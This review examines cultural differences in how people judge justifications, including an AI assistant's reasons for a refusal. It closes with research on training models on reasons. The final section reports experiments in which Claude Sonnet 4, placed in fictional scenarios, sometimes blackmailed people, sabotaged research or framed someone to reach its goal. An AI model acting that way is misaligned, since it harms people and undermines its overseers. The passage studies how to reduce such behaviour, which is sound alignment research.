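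The first Japanese version ended both girls' claims with the particle *yo*, which made them sound natural but also certain. The researchers removed it because they suspected it made the good and bad arguments seem more alike. Repeating the question had also puzzled the children, so the researchers stopped doing that too, and we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to removing *yo*. Still, anyone translating justifications should check how confident a sentence sounds as well as what it means.

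Adults also share standards across cultures. Castelain, Girotto and colleagues, in *Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population*, found that indigenous Maya in Guatemala reasoned better after discussing problems in groups, as Westerners do. One reason is that people can recognize a good argument when someone else makes it. Japanese adults also benefited from discussion, but in one experiment the benefit was delayed. *The benefits of argumentation are cross-culturally robust* (2016) suggests that participants felt pressure to preserve harmony and yielded to their partners even when they knew this would not make their answers more accurate. If so, what people say about an argument in front of others can differ from what they think of it, so an auditor should have readers rate justifications individually before any group discussion.

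People in different countries also largely agree about what counts as knowledge. A woman with a lottery ticket has excellent grounds for thinking it will lose, but most people deny that she knows it will. Philosophers tested whether three surprising patterns in Americans' judgments about knowledge, one of them involving a lottery, also appear in mainland China, Taiwan and South Korea, and all three did. But in 2018, Waterman and colleagues found that most Chinese and American participants stopped attributing knowledge to someone in a case that raised a skeptical doubt, while most Indian participants still attributed it.

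People in different countries may still give different weight to the same good reasons. Choosing between an eyewitness and a circular argument is easy, but most disputes about justifications involve reasons that are all fairly good. Mercier and colleagues note that adults in France, the Netherlands and Germany differ in how they evaluate arguments. Shared standards probably rule out very bad reasons in every country but allow disagreement about the rest.

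### Reasons to put in the study

An auditor can leave out the tasks on attention and perception, because how someone describes a fish tank has no clear connection with whether she accepts an assistant's reason for refusing. In the triads, a "relationship" is any link between things, including the link between a cow and grass, while a role reason appeals to what people in a relationship owe each other. The triads look more promising than the other tasks because the Chinese children's remark that the mother takes care of the baby sounds like a role reason, but people could notice such links all the time without thinking that they create duties.

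The contrast between a single principle and a compromise is the best candidate, because Briley and colleagues found it in the reasons that people gave. For the family example, the auditor could use this pair:

- Principle: "Honesty matters more than privacy here."
- Compromise: "Honesty and privacy both matter here."

Each reason has six words and mentions the same two values. The prediction is that readers in China or Japan will rate the compromise reason higher, relative to the principle, than readers in the United States will. Readers everywhere may prefer the compromise reason in this story, because the assistant neither hides the news nor reports it, which is itself something of a compromise. If nearly everyone gave that reason the highest rating, the study could miss a difference between countries, so the auditor should add a scenario in which the assistant firmly takes one side.

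The auditor could also test whether people prefer a justification that includes a point against itself. Davis and colleagues gave people strong arguments for funding a scientific project, and gave some of them weak arguments against it too. The weak arguments made Koreans less favorable to the project and Americans more favorable. The auditor could give all readers the role reason, then add "Hiding it would save you an awkward evening" for half of them. The other half would get a sentence of the same length that raises no objection, such as "You asked me about this news this evening." If the result carries over, the objection should weaken the justification in Korea and strengthen it in the United States. This would matter because a developer could easily train a model to acknowledge the other side in every refusal, assuming that all users find it reasonable.

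The case for testing general rules against particular facts is weaker. The eagle and penguin experiments were about whether a conclusion follows, and someone can be good at logic without thinking that an assistant should follow rules strictly. An auditor with room for more items could compare "I don't hide news from people who share an account" with "Your parents read this account every day", but should treat the result as exploratory. This pair also overlaps with the contrast between person and situation, so interpreting a difference would require a follow-up test.

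She should include at least one circular reason as a check, such as "I won't hide this, because hiding it is something I won't do." Readers in every country should rate it well below the other reasons. If readers in one country don't, poor translation or inattention is a more likely cause than culture.

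## Choosing what to test: moral reasons that differ and moral reasons that are shared

Readers may also care which value a reason appeals to, such as honesty, family duty or avoiding harm. Researchers have compared moral judgments across cultures for decades but have not all measured the same thing, so an auditor who uses their results has to know what each study measured.

Two readers who learn that the assistant refused to hide the daughter's news may disagree about the verdict (whether the refusal was right). If they agree on the verdict, they may still disagree about the reason. They may also disagree about moral status, if one thinks hiding such news from parents would be wrong anywhere and the other thinks each family can decide for itself. Only disagreement about reasons bears directly on justifications, but the auditor has to ask about verdict and status too because either can affect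 how readers rate a reason.

### What counts as a moral matter

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues hold that people in all cultures connect morality with harm, rights and justice. Even young children say that hitting someone would still be wrong in another country, or if adults allowed it. A convention, such as wearing a school uniform, applies only where people have adopted it.

In 1987 the anthropologist Richard Shweder and two colleagues challenged this view. They asked Brahmin and low-caste adults and children in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar, and a group of North Americans, about the moral status of practices involving food, clothing and sex roles, as well as harm and injustice. According to *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993), all the Indian groups treated these practices as universal obligations, while the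 Americans considered some of them conventions.

Turiel's side replied that the two groups had not judged the same acts. In one story, a widow eats fish. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, so the widow would act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans saw only an arbitrary rule about food. Both groups might agree that insulting one's spouse is wrong and differ only in what they believe about fish. The family example has the same weakness. A reader who assumes that the parents went into debt for their daughter's training will see more harm in the secret than a reader who assumes they won't mind. The auditor should therefore ask readers to say who would be hurt and how.

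Haidt and colleagues designed their own study to meet this objection. They wrote stories about acts that are offensive but harm nobody. In one, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In another, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with it. They interviewed 360 people in Recife, in Brazil's poor northeast, in Porto Alegre, in its wealthier south, and in Philadelphia. In each city, they interviewed 30 adults and 30 children from a richer group and the same numbers from a poorer one. The interviews covered verdict, reason and moral status. Interviewers asked whether each act was wrong and why, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. They also asked whether the custom would be acceptable in a country where people often did it.

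Adults' judgments of moral status differed more by social class than by nationality. The poorer adults judged the acts universally wrong in 63 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the city, while the richer adults, all university students, did so in only 14 to 29 percent. The groups saw harm about equally often. Differences between adults in different cities were significant only when the analysis was limited to cases that participants had called both harmless and offensive. Haidt later wrote that variation by class within the two nations was much greater than variation between them. Among the children, both class and city mattered. Even the richer children in Recife judged the acts universally wrong 82 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for richer children in Philadelphia.

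The richer and poorer participants differed in more than class. In Philadelphia, all the richer participants were White and all the poorer ones were Black, and the researchers recruited the adults on a university walkway and outside a McDonald's. But in Porto Alegre, all the participants were White, and their moral judgments still differed by class. An auditor who compared students in Recife with students in Philadelphia would have missed most of the moral disagreement within each city, so auditors should recruit people with different levels of education and income in each country.

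People can think an act is wrong without calling it "immoral", and the acts they call immoral can differ between cultures. In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Buchtel, Guan and colleagues first asked students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and mainland China for examples of immoral behavior. They then gave 26 of the behaviors to 480 other students, who labeled each one "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". Seventy percent of the Beijing students called spitting on the street immoral, compared with 11 percent of the Western students. Only 42 percent of the Beijing students called killing a person immoral, compared with 81 percent of the Western students. The other Beijing students chose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", perhaps because they thought of killing as a matter for the law.

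In a third study, American and Chinese participants also rated how harmful and how uncivilized each behavior was. Across the 26 behaviors, the share of Americans who called a behavior immoral very closely tracked how harmful they rated it (a correlation of 0.92). Among Chinese participants, the share correlated only weakly with harmfulness (0.27) but strongly with incivility (0.83). The two groups largely agreed on which behaviors were harmful (0.80), so they differed mainly in what they meant by "immoral".

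Translation is only part of this problem, because the Hong Kong students answered with the same Chinese word as the Beijing students but mostly fell between them and the Western students. An auditor should ask how good a reason is, never how moral it is, because a reader in Beijing could think preventing harm is an excellent reason for the refusal without associating it with the word "moral".

Several of the 26 behaviors are close to the family example. Of the Beijing students, 74 percent considered it immoral to be disrespectful to one's parents, compared with 30 percent of the Western students. For reading someone's diary without permission, the figures were 83 and 63 percent. For lying about important things, they were 47 and 58 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. If people's reasons reflect what they consider immoral, the auditor would expect respect for parents to divide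 the countries more than honesty does. She would also expect Chinese readers to take the daughter's privacy seriously, which a simple picture of China as family-minded would miss. But these are only predictions, because Buchtel and colleagues did not ask anyone for reasons.

### Which reasons people give

Shweder later proposed that people talk about morality in three ways, which cultures use to different degrees. In the ethics of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences, and morality protects her from harm and injustice and secures her rights. In the ethics of community, she has a role in a group and owes others duty, respect and obedience. In the ethics of divinity, she is a spiritual being who should avoid pollution and degradation, even when nobody is hurt.

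Haidt and colleagues used this scheme to sort the 1,620 justifications that their participants gave. They had to add a category for bare statements of a norm, such as "Because it's wrong to eat your dog". These are the results for adults, in percent:

| Group | Autonomy | Community | Divinity | Bare norm | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 15 | 29 | 7 | 21 | 27 |
| Recife, richer | 37 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 27 |
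| Porto Alegre, poorer | 23 | 32 | 14 | 11 | 20 |
| Porto Alegre, richer | 39 | 22 | 14 | 6 | 19 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 16 | 31 | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| Philadelphia, richer | 59 | 11 | 9 | 4 | 17 |

The students in Philadelphia stand out, and most AI developers would probably find their reasons the most familiar. But these adults differ less in the reasons they accept than they appear to in the table. The Philadelphia students found nothing wrong in 60 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent for the poorer adults in the same city. Many of the students were therefore defending an act that others were condemning, which calls for different reasons. The obvious reason for saying an act is fine is freedom of choice, which the table counts under autonomy.

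The children's answers support this suspicion. Most children in every group condemned every act, and class made no significant difference to how often they used any of the three ethics. In Philadelphia, 26 percent of the poorer children's reasons and 27 percent of the richer children's appealed to autonomy. The cities still differed. In Recife the figures were 15 and 13 percent, while children in Porto Alegre appealed to community most often. The children's answers are better evidence than the adults' that people in different places give different reasons, although even the children did not all reach the same verdict. Behavior-matched justifications remove this problem by giving every reader reasons for the same refusal.

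Bare norms deserve more attention than a leftover category usually gets. Someone who answers "because you're not supposed to" assumes that the rule needs no support and that the listener already knows it, which is very close to common sense as defined at the start. Poorer adults answered this way two to five times as often as richer adults in the same city. A model whose training rewards fuller reasoning may never do so, and some readers may wonder why it explains what everybody knows.

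One difficulty in sorting the reasons also applies to the honesty reason. In one story, a son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but then is too busy to go. People who condemned him most often said that he had broken his promise. The researchers could not classify this answer, because it could mean that he broke a contract, failed in a duty to his mother, or broke a rule that people repeat to children. "I am committed to being honest" is just as ambiguous. Two readers may both rate it 6 out of 7, one because the parents have a right to the truth and the other because families should not deceive each other. Asking "Why is that a good reason?" would reveal the difference.

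The reasons people give for a moral judgment may also differ from what led them to it. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, people's judgments of whether an act was universally wrong matched whether it would bother them in 70 percent of cases, and matched whether they saw any harm in it in 56 percent. In the groups that mostly permitted the acts, harm was the better predictor. The auditor therefore can't assume that a reader who cites harm would change her mind if the harm were removed.

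### What tips a verdict

Other researchers test which of two conflicting moral considerations people put first. In 1990 Joan Miller and two colleagues reported that almost all their Indian participants saw helping friends and strangers as a moral obligation, while North Americans saw it as a personal choice. In 1992 she and David Bersoff asked what a person should do when a duty to a friend or relative conflicts with justice. In one dilemma, a man can deliver the rings to his best friend's wedding only by stealing a train ticket. Most Indians put the personal duty first, while most Americans put justice first.

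This is good evidence that the two groups weighed the considerations differently. But the considerations favored different acts, so the study can't show how participants would compare two reasons for the same act. An Indian participant might let the man take the ticket and still consider "stealing is unfair" a sensible reason for leaving it. In the family example, both duty to the parents and fairness to everyone on the account support the refusal. The prediction is that Indian readers will rate duty to the parents higher, relative to fairness, than American readers do. Miller and Bersoff's result makes this plausible but doesn't establish it.

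Wrongdoers also offer reasons, and societies differ in how far these soften a verdict. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, read short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small traditional societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the others were Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa. In each story, a man struck someone, poisoned a well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions he did it on purpose or had a motive, and in others he did it by accident or had a motive not to. Participants rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, how much punishment he deserved and how it would affect his reputation.

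Across the ten societies combined, the odds of a judgment one point harsher were about five times as high when an act was intentional or had a motive. The factor was 20 for theft and only 1.5 for the food taboo. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa, in the Pacific. Other researchers have reported that people in the region around Yasawa discourage speculation about why others act as they do.

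Barrett and colleagues also tested five excuses for hitting someone. Self-defense and necessity softened judgments in every society. In the necessity case, a man had to hit someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes softened judgments a great deal in Los Angeles but not at all on Yasawa. No society excused a man who hit a weak person because he believed, unlike his community, that this was praiseworthy and would toughen the victim up.

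These findings concern how severely people judge human wrongdoers, and an assistant that declines a request is in a very different position. Still, they suggest caution about two justifications a chatbot can easily give. "I meant well" may count for much less in some places than in California, and "My values are different from yours" may not be accepted anywhere.

### Morals that many societies share

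So far the evidence favors difference, partly because researchers looked for it. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for moral values that societies share. They theorized that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicted that every society would therefore approve of seven kinds of behavior: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property. They searched an archive of anthropologists' reports for passages about these behaviors in 60 societies, chosen to represent all regions of the world, and coded whether each passage presented the behavior as good or bad.

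Of 962 such observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where one report described people admiring open theft as a show of dominance, although seven other passages showed people there valuing property. Coders found approval of respecting property in 90% of the societies, helping family in 78%, helping one's group in 73%, returning favors or injuries in 72%, respecting superiors in 58%, bravery in 53% and fair division in 15%.

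The low figures are not evidence that people in the remaining societies lack these values. Coders tended to find more of the seven in societies with more passages in the archive. Fair division also had a narrow definition, which the independent coder at first applied so differently that agreement was poor. Coders sometimes disagreed on whether a passage praised a behavior, but one never saw praise where another saw condemnation. The method is therefore a good way to look for societies that condemn a behavior such as helping one's family, and the coders found none.

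The study is biased toward approval, however. Its instructions counted any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a positive judgment, so the result could depend on an anthropologist's choice of words. The reports also describe what a society as a whole is said to value, with little about its dissenters. The study measured verdicts on behavior, and in a published comment the psychologist Paul Bloom objects that it doesn't explain why people consider these behaviors moral. He adds that people also moralize many things that have little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead.

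Curry and colleagues could record that a value was present, but not how strongly people held it or what they did when two values conflicted. They point out this gap themselves, and it is the most important one for an audit. They had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others. Another commentator, the philosopher David Wong, notes that people within a single tradition also disagree about such conflicts. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

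People who share the same values can therefore still prefer different justifications. In the family example, readers thinking of the parents could see helping family as a reason for the refusal, while readers thinking of the daughter could see it as a reason against. They could disagree in this way even if every society in the archive approved of helping family.

People in different countries can also rank choices in the same order but differ in how acceptable they find each one. In 2020 Awad and colleagues published the answers of 70,000 people in 42 countries to three dilemmas about killing one person to save several from a runaway trolley. In every country, people found it most acceptable to divert the trolley onto a side track where it would kill one person, less acceptable to divert it so that one person's body stopped it, and least acceptable to push someone in front of it. But the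 acceptability of each sacrifice varied considerably between countries. The study again measured verdicts, but justifications could follow the same pattern. If readers everywhere put the same reason first, the model can lead with that reason everywhere, even if readers in some countries prefer it only slightly. If the order reverses between countries, no single default will suit them all. The auditor should report whether the order changes between countries and how large the differences are.

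### Moral reasons to put in the study

An auditor could take her list of reasons from an existing theory. The best known is moral foundations theory, which names care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity as universal moral concerns. According to *Decoding morality across cultures* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024), the theory was meant to explain why moral judgments vary across cultures. Researchers measure the five concerns with a questionnaire. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari) describes how a version with six concerns was developed, starting with a trial on 840 people in the United States and India. These questionnaires, which researchers now also give to AI models, measure moral concerns in general, so someone who scores high on authority may still dislike it when software appeals to authority.

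The theory's list also has gaps. Curry and colleagues object that it has no separate category for duties to kin, for returning favors or for property, all of which were common in the 60 societies they studied. Their own list leaves out purity, as well as harm as such. It is safer to draw on several lists and include a type of reason if there is evidence that people somewhere use it or that cultures weigh it differently.

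Divinity is a doubtful candidate for testing. Haidt and colleagues rarely heard reasons based on it except about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before eating it, so one exploratory item is enough. Reasons based on manners are worth including because of the Chinese results on incivility, and reasons that only cite a rule are worth including because of the results from poorer adults in Brazil and Philadelphia.

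All these reasons support a refusal, which puts readers who value autonomy at a disadvantage, since their best reason may be that the job was the daughter's own business. The auditor therefore needs a second story in which the account is hers alone and the assistant keeps the news private. For the original story, these eight sentences have thirteen words each:

- Harm: "I won't hide this, because hiding it could hurt your parents very badly."
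- Rights: "I won't hide this, because your parents have a right to see it."
- Role: "I won't hide this, because my job is to serve your parents too."
- Respect for parents: "I won't hide this, because hiding it would show disrespect to your parents."
- Reciprocity: "I won't hide this, because I would not hide their news from you."
- Manners: "I won't hide this, because keeping secrets on a shared account is rude."
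- Divinity: "I won't hide this, because deceiving your mother and father is a sin."
- Bare rule: "I won't hide this, because you're not supposed to hide things from parents."

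## How people in different countries judge a machine's reasons

Almost all the experiments on attribution, reasoning and morality asked people to judge other people. Someone who accepts a reason from a nurse may reject the same reason from an AI assistant because it has no parents and perhaps no beliefs. Peters and Carman still argue that the cultural differences probably carry over to AI. They call an explanation of an AI output internalist if it cites something inside the system, such as what it "thinks", and externalist if it cites the system's task, a rule or the social setting. These terms correspond to dispositional and situational attribution for human behavior.

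One of Peters and Carman's paired examples concerns Wiski, a program that recommends exercises to students. The internalist version is "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise", and the externalist one is "In most Wiski users with your current level, this level matched that exercise". Peters and Carman suspect that many people in collectivist cultures, where people tend to see themselves as bound up with others, would find the externalist kind more satisfactory. But readers anywhere might prefer the second sentence simply because it adds a fact about other students, so an auditor would have to rewrite the pair before using it.

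### An inference without a direct test

Peters and Carman reviewed 206 studies, published between 2012 and July 2022, in which researchers asked people about explanations of AI decisions. None compared reactions to internalist and externalist explanations, and in 193 (94 percent) the researchers showed no awareness that culture might limit their conclusions. Nearly half of the studies did not report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 (81 percent) sampled only Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations. Seventy-five of the 107 (70 percent) drew at least one conclusion about users or people in general, and 63 of those 75 had only Western participants.

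These figures show that researchers neglected culture, but not that culture affects which explanations people like. If people everywhere liked the same explanations, a general claim based on an American sample would be true, even though the sample alone couldn't justify it. The standard for overgeneralizing was also strict, since one sweeping sentence was enough for a paper to be counted.

The inference from how people explain human behavior to how they judge software is also weaker than it looks. Peters and Carman counted an explanation as internalist if it was meant to show the factors behind a model's decision. A bank program's explanation that cites an applicant's low income would therefore count, although income is one of the applicant's circumstances and not part of the program's character. Someone who explains a nurse's behavior by her role might accept that explanation. Peters and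 Carman acknowledge that they inferred the difference in preference from research on human behavior. Direct tests across cultures are still hard to find, so an auditor has to rely on studies of related questions.

### Blame for a robot that does nothing

In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) compared how people in Japan and the United States morally judge robots. For their second experiment, they recruited 811 students in Japan and 518 Americans online. Participants read about four miners on a runaway train. Either a repairman or a repair robot could save them by opening a chute, but this would drop another miner to his death. Participants first said whether opening the chute was permissible. Then they learned what the repairman or robot had done and rated how much blame he or it deserved.

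Participants blamed the robot more than the man when the chute stayed closed (23.7 against 14.3, on a slider from no blame to the most possible) and blamed the two about equally when it opened (42.4 and 41.2). Americans assigned more blame overall, but this pattern did not differ significantly between the countries. The pattern was not significant in the American sample alone, although earlier studies with more than 3,000 Americans had found it.

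Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can imagine why a man would hesitate to kill someone, and excuse him for hesitating, but find this harder with a robot. If so, an assistant that declines a request may have to give a reason where a person would not.

The countries did differ in what they permitted. Among Japanese participants, 50.6 percent would let the robot open the chute, but only 39.7 percent would let the man do so. Americans made almost no distinction (54.8 percent for the robot and 56.8 percent for the man). The first experiment makes this difference less certain. Komatsu and colleagues had 503 Japanese adults judge a similar story about switching the train to a side track, and compared their answers with those of 127 Americans in an earlier study. The Japanese were again about 10 points more permissive toward the robot, but this time the Americans were too, by about 8 points.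 Because the American result changed between experiments, the cultural difference needs another test.

Some participants refused to judge the robot, writing, for instance, that it only follows its programming. In the second experiment, 18.7 percent of the Japanese participants who read about the robot refused, compared with 25.1 percent of the Americans. Most of them did so when explaining their blame ratings. Only 4.6 percent in each country did so when explaining what was permissible. People in both countries therefore seem willing to apply a norm to a machine, even when they think blaming it makes no sense.

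Komatsu and colleagues left these objectors out of their main analysis. An auditor should keep them, because saying "a program can't have that reason" is a judgment of a justification. Leaving them out would also remove a larger share of Americans than of Japanese, which could hide a real difference between the countries.

The robot in these stories never explained itself. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* cites research showing that justifications can restore trust in a robot that violates a norm and reduce the blame it gets. In an experiment in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), the type of answer a robot gave affected how far people trusted it to follow norms in a principled way. Neither result shows whether the same reasons work in different countries.

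### What people want from AI

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people to imagine their ideal AI. Each participant read about one of six future systems, such as one that manages a home or one that analyzes team meetings. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it is for people to control the AI and to feel connected with it. Then they chose between pairs of descriptions, such as an AI with feelings and an AI without them. The lower rows of the table give the share who chose each description.

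| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Keeps a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| Behaves differently across situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |

The Chinese participants rated connection higher than the European Americans did but control lower, so a habit of giving high ratings can't explain the first two rows. European Americans rated control 1.60 points higher than connection, while Chinese participants rated connection 0.09 points higher than control. The 1.69-point difference between these gaps has the same form as a culture-by-reason interaction, although the participants rated wishes rather than reasons. A single figure for the United States would also hide how much African Americans'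 answers differed from European Americans'.

The Chinese participants were younger than the European Americans and more of them were men, but the differences in their answers remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. A bigger limitation is that everyone was describing an imaginary system, so Ge and colleagues don't know whether these wishes predict how people treat a real one.

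The last row suggests that European Americans may like a rule such as "I never hide messages from people who share an account" if most of them want an AI that behaves the same way everywhere. Chinese readers may prefer a reason that refers to this particular family.

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia choose repeatedly between two AI systems for medicine, finance or education. Each system came with four of eleven ethical principles, and the researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight people gave each principle. Across all four countries, privacy had the most weight (0.23), followed by justice and fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16).

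Privacy had a weight of 0.37 in Australia but only 0.08 in China. The statistical model sets the weight of solidarity to zero and measures every other weight relative to it. Most other principles also look weak in China, which could be because Chinese participants valued solidarity more than others did or chose less consistently. The low weight for privacy therefore doesn't by itself show that Chinese people care little about it.

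The order of the principles within a country is safer to interpret. Chinese participants gave fairness (0.14) and transparency (0.13) more weight than avoiding harm (0.04), while Australians gave avoiding harm (0.36) more weight than fairness (0.17) or transparency (0.22). This fits Buchtel and colleagues' finding that Chinese participants linked immorality less closely to harm than Americans did. An auditor could test whether people in China rate the harm reason for the refusal lower, relative to other reasons, than people in Australia do.

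The subject also affected how much weight people gave to avoiding harm, which was 0.15 above average in the medical context and 0.09 below average in the financial one. This difference of 0.24 compares with 0.32 between Australia and China. The largest group that Carroll and colleagues identified, 47 percent of participants, had no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. An auditor should therefore expect many readers in every country to care little about which reason the assistant gives.

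General attitudes to robots are a poor substitute for measuring moral judgments. In Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment, the Japanese participants trusted the robot more than the Americans did and were more willing to attribute feelings to robots, but neither attitude predicted the differences in moral judgment. People can also trust robots and still take the ethics seriously. *General Republics' Opinions on Robot Ethics*, Nomura's older survey of 100 people in each of four countries, found that people in Japan took ethical issues about robots more seriously than people in the United States, Germany and France.

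### Reasons that a machine may not be able to have

Whether a reason is believable can depend on who gives it. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, showed Americans a picture of either a person or a small robot offering a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it. The person or robot explained that it had cookies left over from eating with friends. The 292 participants in the analysis rated this explanation as much more plausible from a person (5.45 out of 7) than from a robot (2.75). Those who found it more plausible also trusted the speaker more and suspected fewer hidden motives.

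The researchers measured plausibility but did not vary it independently, so distrust may have made the story seem implausible rather than the reverse. The experiment still separates two questions that a rating study could confuse: whether a reason is good enough to justify the act, and whether it is believable as this speaker's reason.

The justifications in the family example require readers to believe different things about the assistant. Citing a role requires the least, because a family can give software a job just by setting it up. A skeptical reader may still object that the assistant really serves the company that made it. Citing a duty requires a little more, but Komatsu and colleagues' participants rarely objected to applying a norm to a robot.

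Reasons based on the assistant's own relationship with the family require readers to believe the most about the assistant. "I am loyal to everyone in this family" implies a bond, and "I would not hide their news from you" implies that the assistant treats family members as a friend would. Ge and colleagues' results make it plausible that Chinese readers would accept such reasons more readily than European Americans would. But people can want a connection with an AI and still doubt that it is capable of one. The trust reason avoids this problem because it relies on the relationship between the parents and their daughter.

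The justification "hiding it would show disrespect to your parents" is also a mild rebuke. Elder (2023) observes in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships* that philosophers and psychologists writing in English mostly regard shame as destructive, while Confucian philosophy and many East Asian communities associate it with moral development. A reader in Chicago might rate the justification low because she finds respect for parents a weak reason, or because she doesn't want software to shame her.

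Readers also bring their own common-sense ideas of what is relevant, and these varied even within a single study. Of 698 participants whose comments appear in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), 135 judged AI explanations partly by whether they mentioned factors the participants already considered important or unnecessary. Some rejected any explanation that cited gender, marriage or age.

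The wording of the story can affect people's judgments, as can the wording of the reason. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports that when stories described a robot in mental terms, readers held it more responsible for bad outcomes than for good ones. The pattern reversed after the researchers removed those terms, but they also clarified the question, so the wording may not be the only cause. An auditor should avoid mental terms, writing "the assistant did not hide the message" rather than "the assistant felt that hiding it was wrong".

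### What to assume and what to measure

An auditor can reasonably assume that American and Japanese readers will apply norms to an assistant, and that readers will care whether a reason suits a machine. She should treat everything else from the research on human behavior as a source of hypotheses. She has no basis for predicting how large the differences between countries will be, or which reason will rank first in each country.

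Research is thinnest outside a few rich countries and China. The cross-national studies by Komatsu, Ge, Carroll and Nomura covered six countries in total (the United States, Japan, China, Germany, Australia and France), none of them in South Asia, Africa or Latin America. Peters and Carman cite a 2022 review that found only three papers on explainable AI involving people from the Global South. Some of the clearest differences in how people judge human behavior are between India and the United States, so Indian readers should be a priority for an audit.

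For each justification, the auditor should ask two separate questions: whether it is a good reason for the refusal, and whether an AI assistant could really have that reason. She can also include a pair that changes only what the sentence implies about the machine:

- Commitment: "I won't hide this, because I am committed to being honest."
- Design: "I won't hide this, because I was designed to be honest."

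Both justifications have eleven words and appeal to honesty, but one states a commitment and the other describes the AI's design. Carroll and colleagues used "designed to be fair" in their own materials to avoid suggesting that an AI has motives. If readers in one country reject the commitment but accept the design, they object to the idea of a machine with commitments, and the developer may only need to change the wording. If they find both justifications believable but rate both low, they probably consider honesty a weak reason for this refusal, and new wording won't help.

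## How training on reasons changes what a model does

Developers can train an AI assistant on reasons, whether or not it can have reasons of its own, and this training may change what it does. A cultural audit assumes that it does change behavior, because if the reasons in training data had no effect beyond that of the behavior they accompany, it would hardly matter whose reasons they were.

Developers have already acted on this assumption. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trained its models on the text of its safety rules and taught them to reason about those rules before answering. When OpenAI reorganized its spec in October 2026, it admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI is now exploring ways to train models to understand why its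 principles matter.

### Examples that fit several principles

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on a thousand conversations like the family example, in which someone asks the assistant to hide a message from a relative who shares the account, and the assistant refuses. A model could produce all thousand refusals by never hiding anything from anyone, by never hiding anything from people who share an account, or by never hiding anything from relatives. Another thousand refusals of the same kind would not distinguish these principles. Like the four justifications in the family example, they lead to different behavior only in other cases, such as a request to keep the news from a recruiter, where only the first principle requires a refusal.

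Probability theory makes the point exact. For two principles A and B and a set of training examples D:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The left side is the odds of A against B after the examples. On the right, the first factor is the odds before the examples, and the second is how much better A predicts them than B does. If both principles predict every refusal, the second factor is 1, so the odds don't change however many examples there are. What the model does in new cases then depends on what it had learned earlier, mostly from the text it was first trained on.

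Now suppose one of the refusals includes the reason "because I am committed to being honest", and that this reason is nine times as likely if the refusal comes from a principle of honesty (A) as if it comes from a principle of serving everyone on the account (B). Starting from even odds, the stated reason raises the probability of A to 90 percent, which a thousand refusals without a reason could not do. Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation, but the calculation explains why a few words of justification might matter more than many more examples.

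However, a model might learn the sentence only as something to write after a refusal, and decide what to do in some other way. Training on reasons would then change the reasons it gives but not how it behaves. To find out, researchers have to test the model on cases that were not in the training data.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li et al., 2026) describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers first taught models different reasons during midtraining, an extra stage between initial training and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the models on identical data about cheese preferences. The models ended up with either pro-affordability or pro-America views, depending on the reasons they had been taught, and the identical preference data can't explain that difference. The experiment is the training counterpart of behavior-matched justifications, and it bears more directly on a cultural audit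 than any other result on rationales.

### Correct behavior with and without ethical reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues asked whether reasons make good behavior more reliable. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where an AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22 percent of the tests. The researchers then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a very similar temptation and resisted it. This lowered the rate only to 15 percent.

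Next, the researchers gave the model that wrote the transcripts extra instructions, such as to be "deeply committed to honesty", and deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every transcript, but it now wrote more about its ethics and values. Training on the best set of these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3 percent. The researchers had switched off the model's hidden thinking, so the reasoning here was the explanation that a user would see.

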